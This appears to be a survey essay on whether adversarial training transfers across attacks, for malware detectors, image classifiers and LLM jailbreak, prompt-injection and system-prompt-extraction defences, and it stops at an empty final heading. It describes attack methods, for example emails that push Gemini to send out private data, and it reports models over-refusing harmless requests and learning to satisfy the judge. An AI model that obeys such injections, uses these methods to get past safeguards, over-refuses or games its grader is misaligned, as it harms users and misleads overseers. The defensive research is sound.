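Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested whether a malware detector's robustness to each of two attacks, PGD and MalGuise, carries over to the other. The detector turns a Windows program into a picture and classifies the picture with an image network, and its developers retrain it every month as new malware appears. PGD changes the picture directly, altering every pixel slightly. MalGuise changes the program without altering what it does, so only small parts of the picture change.

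Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors caught before the attack, so the success rates have the same denominator across detectors. Li and colleagues average their results over five months because these shared sets are sometimes small, ranging from 54 to 541 programs depending on the month and the detector's threshold.

| Detector | PGD success | MalGuise success |
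|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 13% |
| Trained on PGD | 2% to 5% for the better versions | Mostly no lower than with no adversarial training |
| Trained on MalGuise | 100% | 3% to 5% |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack but not against the other. Detectors trained on MalGuise had no resistance to PGD, even at the small budget of 2/255 used for the PGD success rates in the table. Detectors trained on PGD gained no consistent protection against MalGuise, and at two of the three thresholds nearly all of them did about as badly as the undefended detector or worse. The two attacks have little in common beyond their goal, and neither attack permits all the changes the other does.

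Even among PGD attacks, robustness to a weaker attack carried over poorly to a stronger one. At a 2% false alarm rate, attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 70% of the time against the best version of the detector trained at 2/255 and every time against the weakest. Training the best version at 8/255 instead cut the success rate to 9%. The larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does, so detectors trained at 8/255 also resisted the weaker attack, generally better than those trained at 2/255.

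The best choice of training data to perturb also depends on the attack. Each month's training set combines older malware with a small sample of recent programs. Against PGD, perturbing both gave the best protection. Against MalGuise, perturbing the recent programs alone was enough. Perturbing the older ones too lowered the attack's success rate only from about 5% to 3%, but it cut the share of unaltered malware detected by 32 to 44 percentage points and raised monthly training time from under an hour to more than 18 hours. None of the nine detectors was trained on both attacks together, so the study didn't test whether a single detector could resist both.

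## Does adversarial training of language models hold up against other attacks?

A malware detector chooses between two labels, one of which is correct. Chatbots produce open-ended text, so experimenters need new definitions of a perturbation, a successful attack and a good score on clean data.

Most of this work concerns requests that a model should refuse. The perturbations reword the request or add text to it, and refusal remains the right response to every version. An attack succeeds if the model writes something harmful, and a second language model, the judge, usually decides whether it did. The attack success rate is the share of all harmful requests in the test on which the attack succeeds, including any that the model would have answered without an attack.

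For language models, the clean column of the train-by-test table splits into two measures, usefulness and how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model can resist every attack by being useless. One of the defences that Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared in *ATTENTIONSWITCH* had this effect. After fine-tuning on 30 example prompts, the chat model OpenChat-3.5 rejected 99.95% of attacks but gave a helpful reply to only 1.2% of ordinary instructions. Its score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, fell from 63.5% to 24.2%, about what guessing would score. Experimenters measure usefulness through exams or ratings of chat replies. A common test of refusals, XSTest, has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?"

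Adversarial training tends to make refusals more common. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains attacking and defending models against each other and rewards the attacker only when the defender's reply is harmful. Because the attacker gets no reward for tricking the defender into refusing an innocent question, only the harmless examples in the training data can prevent unnecessary refusals.

The judge also makes mistakes. Obidov and colleagues had a person label 540 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 525 of the labels matched. On harmful prompts about 4% differed, which is more than the gap between several of the defences in the study. If the judge that scores the test also supplied the training signal, the model may have learned to score well with that judge. *Peer Pressure* avoids this by using evaluation judges that other groups trained on other data.

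### Concrete prompts, continuous changes, and both

Many of the training methods share a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\hat x$ is an attacked prompt, $\hat y$ a harmful reply to it, and $y_s$ a safe reply. Lowering the first two terms makes the harmful reply less likely and the safe one more likely. The last term uses an ordinary prompt $x$ with its usual answer $y$ to keep the model useful.

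The methods differ in how they find $\hat x$. Some train on real text prompts, which take a lot of computation to optimise. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attack can't nudge a prompt slightly in a harmful direction as it can a pixel, and has to try many substitutions instead. One such method took 16 hours on eight data-centre chips for a model with 7 billion parameters.

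Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids this by attacking the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first turns each token. CAT shifts these numbers with small gradient steps, much as PGD shifts pixels, and needed about a tenth of the chip time on the same model. But the shifted numbers usually don't match any real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type.

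Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *MixAT*. Their method rewords a harmful request in one of 40 persuasive styles, then shifts the embeddings of the reworded version. The permitted set is

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $R(x)$ contains the rewordings of request $x$. Half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from the plain request. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. All columns are percentages, and the last is the share of requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded, including the plain request.

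| Training | Harmless requests answered | Persuasive rewording | Automated rewriting | Optimised added text | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| Rewordings only | 84.4 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 |
| Continuous only | 48.4 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| MixAT | 40.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| MixAT with some added text | 47.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

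Training on rewordings gave no protection against optimised added text, and continuous training gave none against automated rewriting, in which another model repeatedly revises the request. The malware detectors were likewise well protected against one attack but had little protection against the other. MixAT protected against both kinds of attack. The success rate of automated rewriting, which was held out of training, fell from 67.5% to 2.5%, though this attack resembles the rewordings in the training data. Optimised added text resembles them less, and it still succeeded on 22.5% of requests. Including it in a tenth of the training mixture cut this to 2.5%, but the attack was then no longer held out, and training took about eight times as long.

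The gains in robustness came with a large loss of usefulness. The MixAT model refused 60% of the harmless questions in XSTest, and its rating on a chat benchmark fell from 73.3 to 55.6. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so testing usefulness with MMLU alone would have missed nearly all of the loss.

MixAT also needs to regenerate its perturbations as the model learns. A version that generated them all in advance on the original model had an at-least-one rate of 52.5% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 25% for standard MixAT.

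### Why the at-least-one rate is higher

Suppose we test three attacks on the same ten harmful requests. The first succeeds on requests 1 and 2, the second on requests 2 and 3, and the third on request 4. Their success rates are 20%, 20% and 10%. Together, the attacks succeed on requests 1 to 4, so the at-least-one rate is 40%.

The rate counts a request if any attack succeeds on it, so it is at least as high as the strongest attack's own rate, and higher whenever another attack succeeds on a request the strongest one missed. AutoAttack applies the same rule to images. For MixAT on Llama 3 8B, adding optimised text succeeded on 9 of the 40 test requests, and the other attacks together succeeded on one more.

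The at-least-one rate suits cases where an attacker can try everything, and it can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the rates for individual tests. On Llama 3 8B, continuous training kept the attack success rate at 7.5% or less in four of the seven tests, but the at-least-one rate was 82.5%.

Dékány and colleagues summarise their results as under 20% for MixAT and over 50% for earlier defences, but some individual results fall outside those ranges. MixAT's rate was 25% on Llama 3 8B unless the training included some added text, compared with 15% on two other models and 7.5% on a third. The version of one earlier defence released by its developers had a rate of 40% on Llama 3 8B, although Dékány and colleagues got 67.5% when they retrained it with the published code. The test used 40 requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 points. A rate of 25% has a 95% margin of about 13 points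 either way, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 82.5% but probably not from 15%.

### When the training prompts leave gaps

An at-least-one rate depends on which attacks the experimenters include, and adding one strong attack can change it greatly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found such an attack, and their paper *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* argues that it exploits a gap in the usual adversarial training.

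Hu and colleagues start from the min-max objective, where a trainer can average the worst-case loss only over a small collection of harmful prompts. This average can be wrong because the attack misses the worst perturbation of each prompt, or because the collection covers ordinary language poorly. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on the first problem. A model may then refuse a carefully optimised attack but still comply when somebody rewords or translates the request, because the new wording lies outside its training data.

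Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), fills in the missing prompts. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which can also work backwards and fill in prompts that would plausibly lead to a given reply. For each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and then applied continuous perturbations to them. They tested the trained models on 100 other requests from a public benchmark. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B in percent:

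| Training | Harmless requests answered | Optimised added text | Automated rewriting | Random variations | Diffusion-generated prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.0 | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous only | 46.4 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with some added text | 45.6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 53.6 | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
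| DAT | 46.4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

MixAT's at-least-one rate is 77% here, against 15% in the test by Dékány and colleagues. The two studies also used different requests, but the diffusion attack is the main cause of the gap, since the other attacks in the table succeeded on at most 4% of requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, another small open model, the rates were 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT.

These figures exaggerate how well DAT generalises compared with the others. The diffusion attack uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts, whereas MixAT and continuous training had not trained on it. On the other attacks in the table, DAT did about as well as MixAT, so its whole advantage over MixAT comes from the diffusion attack. The results do establish that earlier methods left a large gap in robustness to diffusion-generated prompts and that training on such prompts closes much of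 it. They don't show that DAT would do better than MixAT against an attack that neither had trained on.

The last two rows support the claim that coverage and worst-case search are separate problems. Training on generated prompts alone protected well against the diffusion attack, but random variations still succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding continuous perturbations reduced that rate to zero.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether DAT benefited only from having more data, and found that the effectiveness of the training prompts mattered more than their number. The model was robust to the diffusion attack on 78% of requests when trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, but on 39% when trained on the 16 least effective. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

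They also give a theorem. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generator's prompts differ from the real distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions), then the loss on generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the loss on real ones. The theorem is hard to apply to the trained models because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for real language, and because training keeps only the 16 most effective prompts and so no longer follows the generator's distribution.

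In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to harder examples during continuous adversarial training. This makes better use of the prompts in a training set, but it can't add kinds of prompts that the set lacks.

Comparisons across these studies are risky even for the clean scores. Dékány and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B answered 98% of the harmless XSTest questions, while Hu and colleagues report 66% for the same model. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently, so only differences within one study mean much.

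### Does the training attack have to be as long as the real one?

Training and test attacks can differ in how much text they add. Longer added text makes an attack stronger, but it also takes longer to optimise during training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on much shorter added text, with length of order $\sqrt{M}$, is enough to defend against added text of length $M$.

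They proved this for a much simpler system than a chatbot, a transformer with a single layer and no nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear rule, each a list of $d$ numbers with the answer, and the model has to apply the rule to a new case. The attacker adds $M$ more examples to the prompt and can shift each one by a limited amount. After adversarial training with $M_{\text{train}}$ added examples, the error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ of them satisfies

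$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The bound depends on the lengths only through its last term, which is $N^2$ times the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's text becomes four times as long, doubling the training length leaves the bound unchanged.

The proof assumes that the length of the added text is at most of the same order as that of the original prompt, that the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$, that the data are normally distributed, and that training starts from a particular state and runs indefinitely. Training also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. Because the $O$ notation hides constants, a developer can't conclude that training on 10-token attacks will protect against a 100-token attack. The result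 also doesn't imply that training on short attacks is as good as training on long ones, since a larger $M_{\text{train}}$ always lowers the last term.

Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on five open chat models. They trained each on optimised added text of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with eight lengths, from 5 to 120. When the training and test attacks matched in type, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%. This training took 13.8 hours for Vicuna-7B, compared with 20.4 hours at 50 tokens.

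These correlations are consistent with the square-root rule, but success rates would also correlate with many other formulas in which longer attacks help the attacker and longer training helps the defender.

The relationship was weaker for other ways of finding the added text. For two of the four other methods, it held on only some of the models, and the other two methods rarely succeeded after training. Training also helped against automated rewriting, which adds no such text, but training with longer added text didn't help more. Rewriting succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training with 20 tokens, and 55% after training with 50. Robustness therefore carried over from short to long attacks of the same kind, but its transfer to a different kind of attack didn't depend on length in the same way.

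### Training on one family and testing on nine

A November 2026 experiment had more encouraging results on transfer between kinds of attack. Obidov and colleagues' own defence, AttentionSwitch, keeps a model's parameters frozen and learns to amplify or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the processing of each word. It isn't strictly adversarial training, because the attacks aren't regenerated as it learns, but the same question of transfer applies.

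They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, taking all the harmful ones from a single family, and tested it on nine families with 235 prompts each. The table gives averages over five models:

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 8.6 |
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3 | 11.1 |
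| Optimised added text | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| All three families | 96.6 | 10.1 |

Training on any one family of attacks did about as well as training on all three. Even training on plain requests, with no attack in them, raised the rejection rate by 25 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

A likely reason is that the nine families disguise requests differently but make similar requests. A model that refuses a plain harmful request already has the behaviour the defence needs, and AttentionSwitch may strengthen its response to harmful content, which most disguises leave in place. This would explain why the transfer was so much better than between the two malware attacks. It also suggests that transfer should be weakest for attacks that change how the request reads. On DeepSeek-7B, automated rewriting was the hardest family for the versions trained on plain requests and on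 optimised added text, which rejected about 84% of those prompts.

These prompts were fixed. Obidov and colleagues also ran two of the attacks directly against the defended models to generate new prompts, and the defense was weaker against these adaptive attacks, as is usual. The version trained on plain requests rejected about 95% of the fixed prompts from those two families and 85% of the adaptive ones, so the share of attacks that succeeded nearly tripled. Much of the improvement remained, since the undefended models rejected 59% of the adaptive attacks.

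### Guard models that do well on public tests

Many developers also use guard models, separate classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, but it sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

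Young suggests contamination, meaning that the guards' training data contained public test prompts or close copies of them. Public collections of attacks are an obvious source of training data for a guard, and a model that has seen a prompt with its label may remember it. A column that looks held out in the train-by-test table would then be a matched one, and nobody outside the company could tell.

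However, part of the gap may come from the different mix of prompts. At least 500 of the public prompts were ordinary conversations that a guard should let through, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were ones it should block. A guard that let everything through would score at least 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points without any contamination. The mix can't fully explain the gap for Qwen3Guard-8B. Even if all its errors on public prompts were harmful prompts it let through, it blocked more than 80% of the harmful public prompts, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

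The new prompts may also be harder than the public ones. Young wrote many of them to look like business or research requests, whereas many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023. A fairer check for contamination would compare old public prompts with new ones written in the same style. Without that comparison, the results show that scores on public attacks overstate how well these guards perform on other attacks, but not how much of the gap comes from memorization.

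### Developers' own before-and-after reports

Developers can avoid some of these problems because they know what their models were trained on. Google published a comparison of this kind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The prompt injections are placed in an email or calendar entry to make the model send out private information, such as the user's passport number.

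Google ran automated attacks on earlier versions of Gemini, paired the successful ones with safe replies, and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. Training included the tool that sends email but not the one that edits calendars, so the calendar tests measure transfer to a new tool. The comparison model, Gemini 2.0, had no such training. Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the best text found by that attack succeeded. The attacks adapted to the model being tested.

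| Attack | Email, 2.0 (%) | Email, 2.5 (%) | Calendar, 2.0 (%) | Calendar, 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by branching search | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Rewriting with a critic model | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Added random tokens | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the three attacks, the success rate fell by 47 points for both the email tool and the calendar tool, which was absent from training. By that measure, the protection transferred completely. But an attacker would choose the strongest attack, and its success rate against the calendar tool fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The average doesn't show this, just as single-attack rates don't show that at least one attack often succeeds.

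Before running these tests, Google had tried 1,799 prompts it had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools absent from the training data, and they succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. According to the report, testing with these fixed prompts alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model's robustness.

The table has no row for a Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the other differences between the two generations of model. Google suggests that the newer model's greater capability made the natural-language attacks harder to defend against. If so, the training helped more than it appears to from the figures. The clean column also provides little evidence, because it consists mainly of a chat leaderboard score similar to those of other leading models, which can't show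 how much the training reduced clean performance.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that warns the model not to reveal private information had a larger effect on the strongest calendar attack. It cut the attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, without adversarial training, and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The report recommends using both the warning and adversarial training, but notes that the warning may prevent a model from sharing private information with people the user trusts, which some users want.

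OpenAI's comparison is cleaner because it tests the same model before and after training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank any text a tool returns. The tasks are simple, such as never revealing a PIN, and throughout training an attacking model writes new conflicting instructions aimed at the current version of GPT-5-Mini. A short program checks each reply, so there is no judge for the model to deceive.

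The gains carried over to tests unlike the training tasks. When people attacked the model and adapted their attacks as they went, it followed the higher-ranking instructions 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. When the model was given a written safety policy, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although no training task involved judging whether a request was harmful. Guo and colleagues had left such tasks out because a program can't grade them reliably. The average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. But while the score on conflicts between the user and the developer rose from 83% to 95%, the score on conflicts between the developer and the higher-ranking system instructions stayed at 86%.

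They also trained the model on harmless requests that an attacker had reworded to look forbidden. The share of these requests it answered rose from 79% to 100%, but on a similar test from another source its score went from 91% to 90%, so the training did not reduce refusals beyond its own tasks. The model did as well as before on difficult science and mathematics exams. The share of its replies to typical chat questions that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of user preference fell from 46% to 40%.

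## What can held-out attacks tell us about attacks nobody has tried?

A held-out attack is one that experimenters know about and deliberately keep out of training. An unseen attack is any attack absent from training, including those nobody has invented yet. Papers tend to blur the two by testing a defence on a few published attacks left out of its training, then reporting robustness to "unseen attacks".

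Using results on held-out attacks to predict robustness to untried ones assumes that the held-out attacks resemble future attacks, that they did not influence how the developers built the defence, and that future attackers will not choose whatever works best against it. All three assumptions are shaky, especially the last.

### Are the held-out attacks really kept out, and are they typical?

It is harder to keep test results out of developers' decisions than to keep an attack out of the training data, because developers often see test scores when they choose the training budget, when to stop and which version to publish. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained most of their image networks for 200 passes through the data and reported whichever saved version had the highest robust accuracy on the test images. They treated the baseline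 networks the same way, so their comparisons are probably fair, but each score is slightly too high.

A leak can also count against a model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores chatbots on prompts made with published attacks. One attack used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to help write its prompts, and the benchmark also tested a compressed copy of that model. Those prompts may work unusually well against the copy. The attack supplied about one eleventh of the copy's attacked prompts, so the benchmark's developers could bound the effect. If the copy gave unsafe answers to a share $R$ of all attacked prompts, dropping the attack could lower that share by at most $(1-R)/10$, which is 6 percentage points when $R$ is 40%. Dropping it would not have changed the copy's grade.

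It is harder to check whether held-out attacks are typical of later ones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests image models on 23 types of perturbation, all of them synthetic. Earlier research on networks trained from scratch found that robustness to common synthetic changes, such as noise and blur, correlates only weakly with robustness to natural differences between photo collections. Results can therefore be consistent across many tests and still be a poor predictor of robustness to a kind of change that was not tested.

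### How much can a handful of attack types prove?

Suppose for a moment that the premises hold, and that somebody draws $n$ attack types at random from all the types there will ever be. If a share $p$ of those types would beat the model, the chance that none of the $n$ does is $(1-p)^n$. When all $n$ fail, any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to believe. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

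$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attack types tested, all unsuccessful | Share of all types that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that resisted all four held-out attacks in a test could still be vulnerable to half of all attack types. Kang and colleagues' mUAR averages over six held-out attacks. None of their networks resisted all six completely, but even for one that did, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of attack types that could beat it would still be 39%.

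The $n$ in the formula counts types of attack, so ten thousand prompts from one method add only one to it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack, but three of them are versions of one persuasion method whose prompts came from different language models. Counting those three as one leaves ten families and raises the bound for a detector that stopped everything from 22% to 26%. Two other families use a language model to refine the attack, and merging them as well would raise the bound to 28%. Prompts within a family can also be less varied than their number suggests. The released prompts for one attack nearly all contained the same underlying request with different text added at the end, so the researchers built a replacement set with 850 distinct requests.

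To calculate the bound, experimenters also have to define a successful attack. Attacks seldom fail on every request, so experimenters have to set a threshold, such as succeeding on more than one request in ten, before they see the results.

Even if those conditions hold, the bound is too optimistic, because attackers don't choose at random. If only 5% of attack types worked, someone who tried 20 of them blindly would have a 64% chance of finding one that did. People who find one tell others, so the 5% hardly matters after that. The held-out attacks aren't a random sample either, because they come from published work that the defenders have also read. On the other hand, researchers usually publish an attack because it beat something, so published types may be stronger than average. Nobody can say which effect is larger, because nobody can list the full population of attacks being sampled.

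Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that, on an image benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence classified only 3.3% of images correctly under the attack that hurt it most. They also assume that known attacks remain available to attackers, so a fixed model's accuracy against the worst known attack cannot rise over time.

### When the real threat model is larger than the training one

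Dai and colleagues (2022) formalize the problem. Let $S$ be the threat model used in training and $T$ the one the real attacker uses. If $T$ is a subset of $S$, good training results carry over. They call the attacker "unforeseen" when $S$ is a strict subset of $T$, meaning that the attacker can do everything the trainer planned for and more.

Write $L_N(f)$ for the average worst-case loss of a model $f$ under threat model $N$, and $\hat L_S(f)$ for the same quantity measured on the training examples. What the trainer sees is $\hat L_S$, and what matters is $L_T$. The distance between them splits in two:

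$$L_T(f) - \hat L_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat L_S(f)\big]$$

The second bracket comes from learning from a limited sample, and more data normally shrinks it. The first bracket comes from training against different attacks from the ones the model faces, and more examples perturbed within $S$ may not shrink it at all.

To bound the first bracket, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that works on those numbers. They define the *variation* of $h$ under a threat model as the largest distance, averaged over images, between the features of two permitted versions of the same image:

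$$\mathcal V(h,N) = \mathbb E \max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The worst input in $S$ and the worst input in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features differ by at most the variation under $T$. Suppose the classifier's output changes at most $\sigma$ times as fast as the features, and the loss at most $\rho$ times as fast as the output. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

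The trainer can't compute the right-hand side without knowing $T$. The way round this is to assume an *expansion function*, a rising function $s$ with $s(0)=0$ and $\mathcal V(h,T)\le s(\mathcal V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor under consideration. If such a function exists, lowering the variation under $S$ lowers the bound for $T$ too. That suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training:

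$$\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second reduces the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, regardless of its label. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give the share of images that the network still labels correctly when the attacker can choose between the training attack and other attacks. In one column the only other attack is a slight warp, and in the other the attacker can use any of four options (larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, warps and colour shifts).

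| Training | Clean (%) | Training attack (%) | Or warps (%) | Or any of the four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 88.3 | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ with penalty | 84.7 | 67.4 | 33.7 | 11.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 83.0 | 47.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ with penalty | 74.2 | 48.6 | 19.9 | 13.4 |

The penalty helps against attacks not used in training, and the gains are much larger than the variation between runs. It can also be combined with other defences. Adding it to PAT, which limits perturbations by what people notice, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under the strong LPA attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. Still, a network that classifies about one image in eight correctly when the attacker can choose the attack is not robust, and the $\ell_\infty$ version lost nearly nine points of clean accuracy to reach that level.

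The gaps in the theory matter more than the scores. If $S$ contains only the unaltered image, the variation under $S$ is zero for every network while the variation under $T$ can be anything, so no expansion function exists and the bound does not apply to ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and limits such as $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. For neural networks, they only observed something like an expansion function, across 315 saved versions of the networks they had trained.

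The formula also predicts the loss poorly. For a network trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and attacked at 16/255, it gave a loss of 12.85, but the true loss was 2.44. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30 under any attack, so an upper bound of 12.85 rules out very little. For an $\ell_2$ attack with twice the training budget, the formula gave 1.16 and the true loss was 1.51. A valid upper bound can't be lower than the true loss. This one probably was because the variation is estimated with a gradient search, which can miss the maximum.

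The function $s$ also depends on $T$, so we cannot fit it for an attack that nobody has described. Bounds for language models have a similar limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) bounds a model's vulnerability by how unstable its answers are under small changes to the input, but the bound holds only for attacks that stay within a fixed neighbourhood of the original input, which jailbreaks and prompt injections do not. For those, the thesis relies on an empirical pattern, that less stable models are often more vulnerable. The square-root rule from Fu and colleagues covers only longer versions of the training attack.

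### Holding out one attack or a whole family

Theory can't supply the attacks nobody has tried, so experimenters imitate them by holding known attacks out of training. The quality of the imitation depends on which attacks they hold out. Holding out a single attack is the least demanding test, because a similar attack may remain in training. When Serrano and colleagues held PGD out of their deepfake detectors' training, the detectors still trained on FGSM, a similar attack that takes only one step.

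Leaving out a whole family of attacks is a stricter test. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built 5,441 prompts to train and test a detector of prompt injections. Akhi tried to remove obvious shortcuts by placing both malicious and harmless instructions inside and after quoted documents, and by using the vocabulary of attacks in some harmless prompts, such as a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language. A rule based only on the instruction's position would score 54.4% on the prompts built around a document.

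Akhi then trained the same model on two splits of the data. The model scored 100% when Akhi held back a random tenth of the training pool, but 75.5% when Akhi withheld three kinds of attack (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and prompts in other languages). A rule that called everything malicious would have scored 66.0% on the second test. The perfect score came partly from repeated templates, since about 70% of the rows in the random test shared their first 50 characters with a training row. In a repeat of the experiment, the detector still caught every attack placed in or after a document, two kinds it had trained on, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

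Adding 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks to the training set raised accuracy on the part of the test used for this comparison from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model made a comparable difference. So the model had done poorly on these attacks because it hadn't been trained on any examples of them, not because they were hard.

ProtectAI v2, a published detector with the same base model, scored 93.6% on Akhi's held-out split and caught all 300 encoded attacks. Its training data had probably covered those attacks, in which case they were held out only for Akhi's detector. Each detector caught fewer than half of the injections in a different public collection.

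### Four families that may be one

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (October 2026) present AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract the hidden instructions a developer has given a chatbot, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. They trained it on three families of attack and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. It caught every test case from three of the families and 99.9% from the other, with no false alarms.

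The sampling bound for four clean results is a weak 53%, and even four may be too generous a count. Each "family" is a single published method, and they write queries differently: one rephrases, one optimises text, one trains an attacking agent and one mutates existing prompts. But AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one if the two are close enough in meaning, and its final classifier receives only the pattern and strength of those links. Anyone who keeps reworking the same request produces a growing cluster of strong links, whichever method they use.

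The families therefore differ in wording, which the classifier doesn't use, and share the one feature it does use, so it wouldn't be surprising if it treated them alike. The detector's ordinary results also suggest this. On streams of mixed harmless and hostile queries, it caught between 91% and 100% of the hostile ones, with false alarms on up to 3.4% of the harmless ones. Those tests score queries and the held-out test scores whole clusters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But when a held-out test comes out easier than the standard one, it is reasonable to check how much the held-out attacks differed from the training attacks.

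AdvGuard may still be a good detector. If extracting hidden instructions nearly always takes a series of related queries, as Nayan and colleagues argue, then AdvGuard detects something that future attacks will share. Two of the four attacks also ran live against it, revising their queries after each refusal. They recovered the exact hidden prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% with no defence. The researchers concede, though, that a direct request can succeed in one turn, that repeated attempts need not resemble each other, and that very short sessions may escape detection. For this reason, a separate component checks queries one at a time. Working alone, it caught at least 95% of the attacks in one experiment and 69% in another. An informative test would hold out a family of attacks whose queries have few links to each other.

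### Holding out everything after a date

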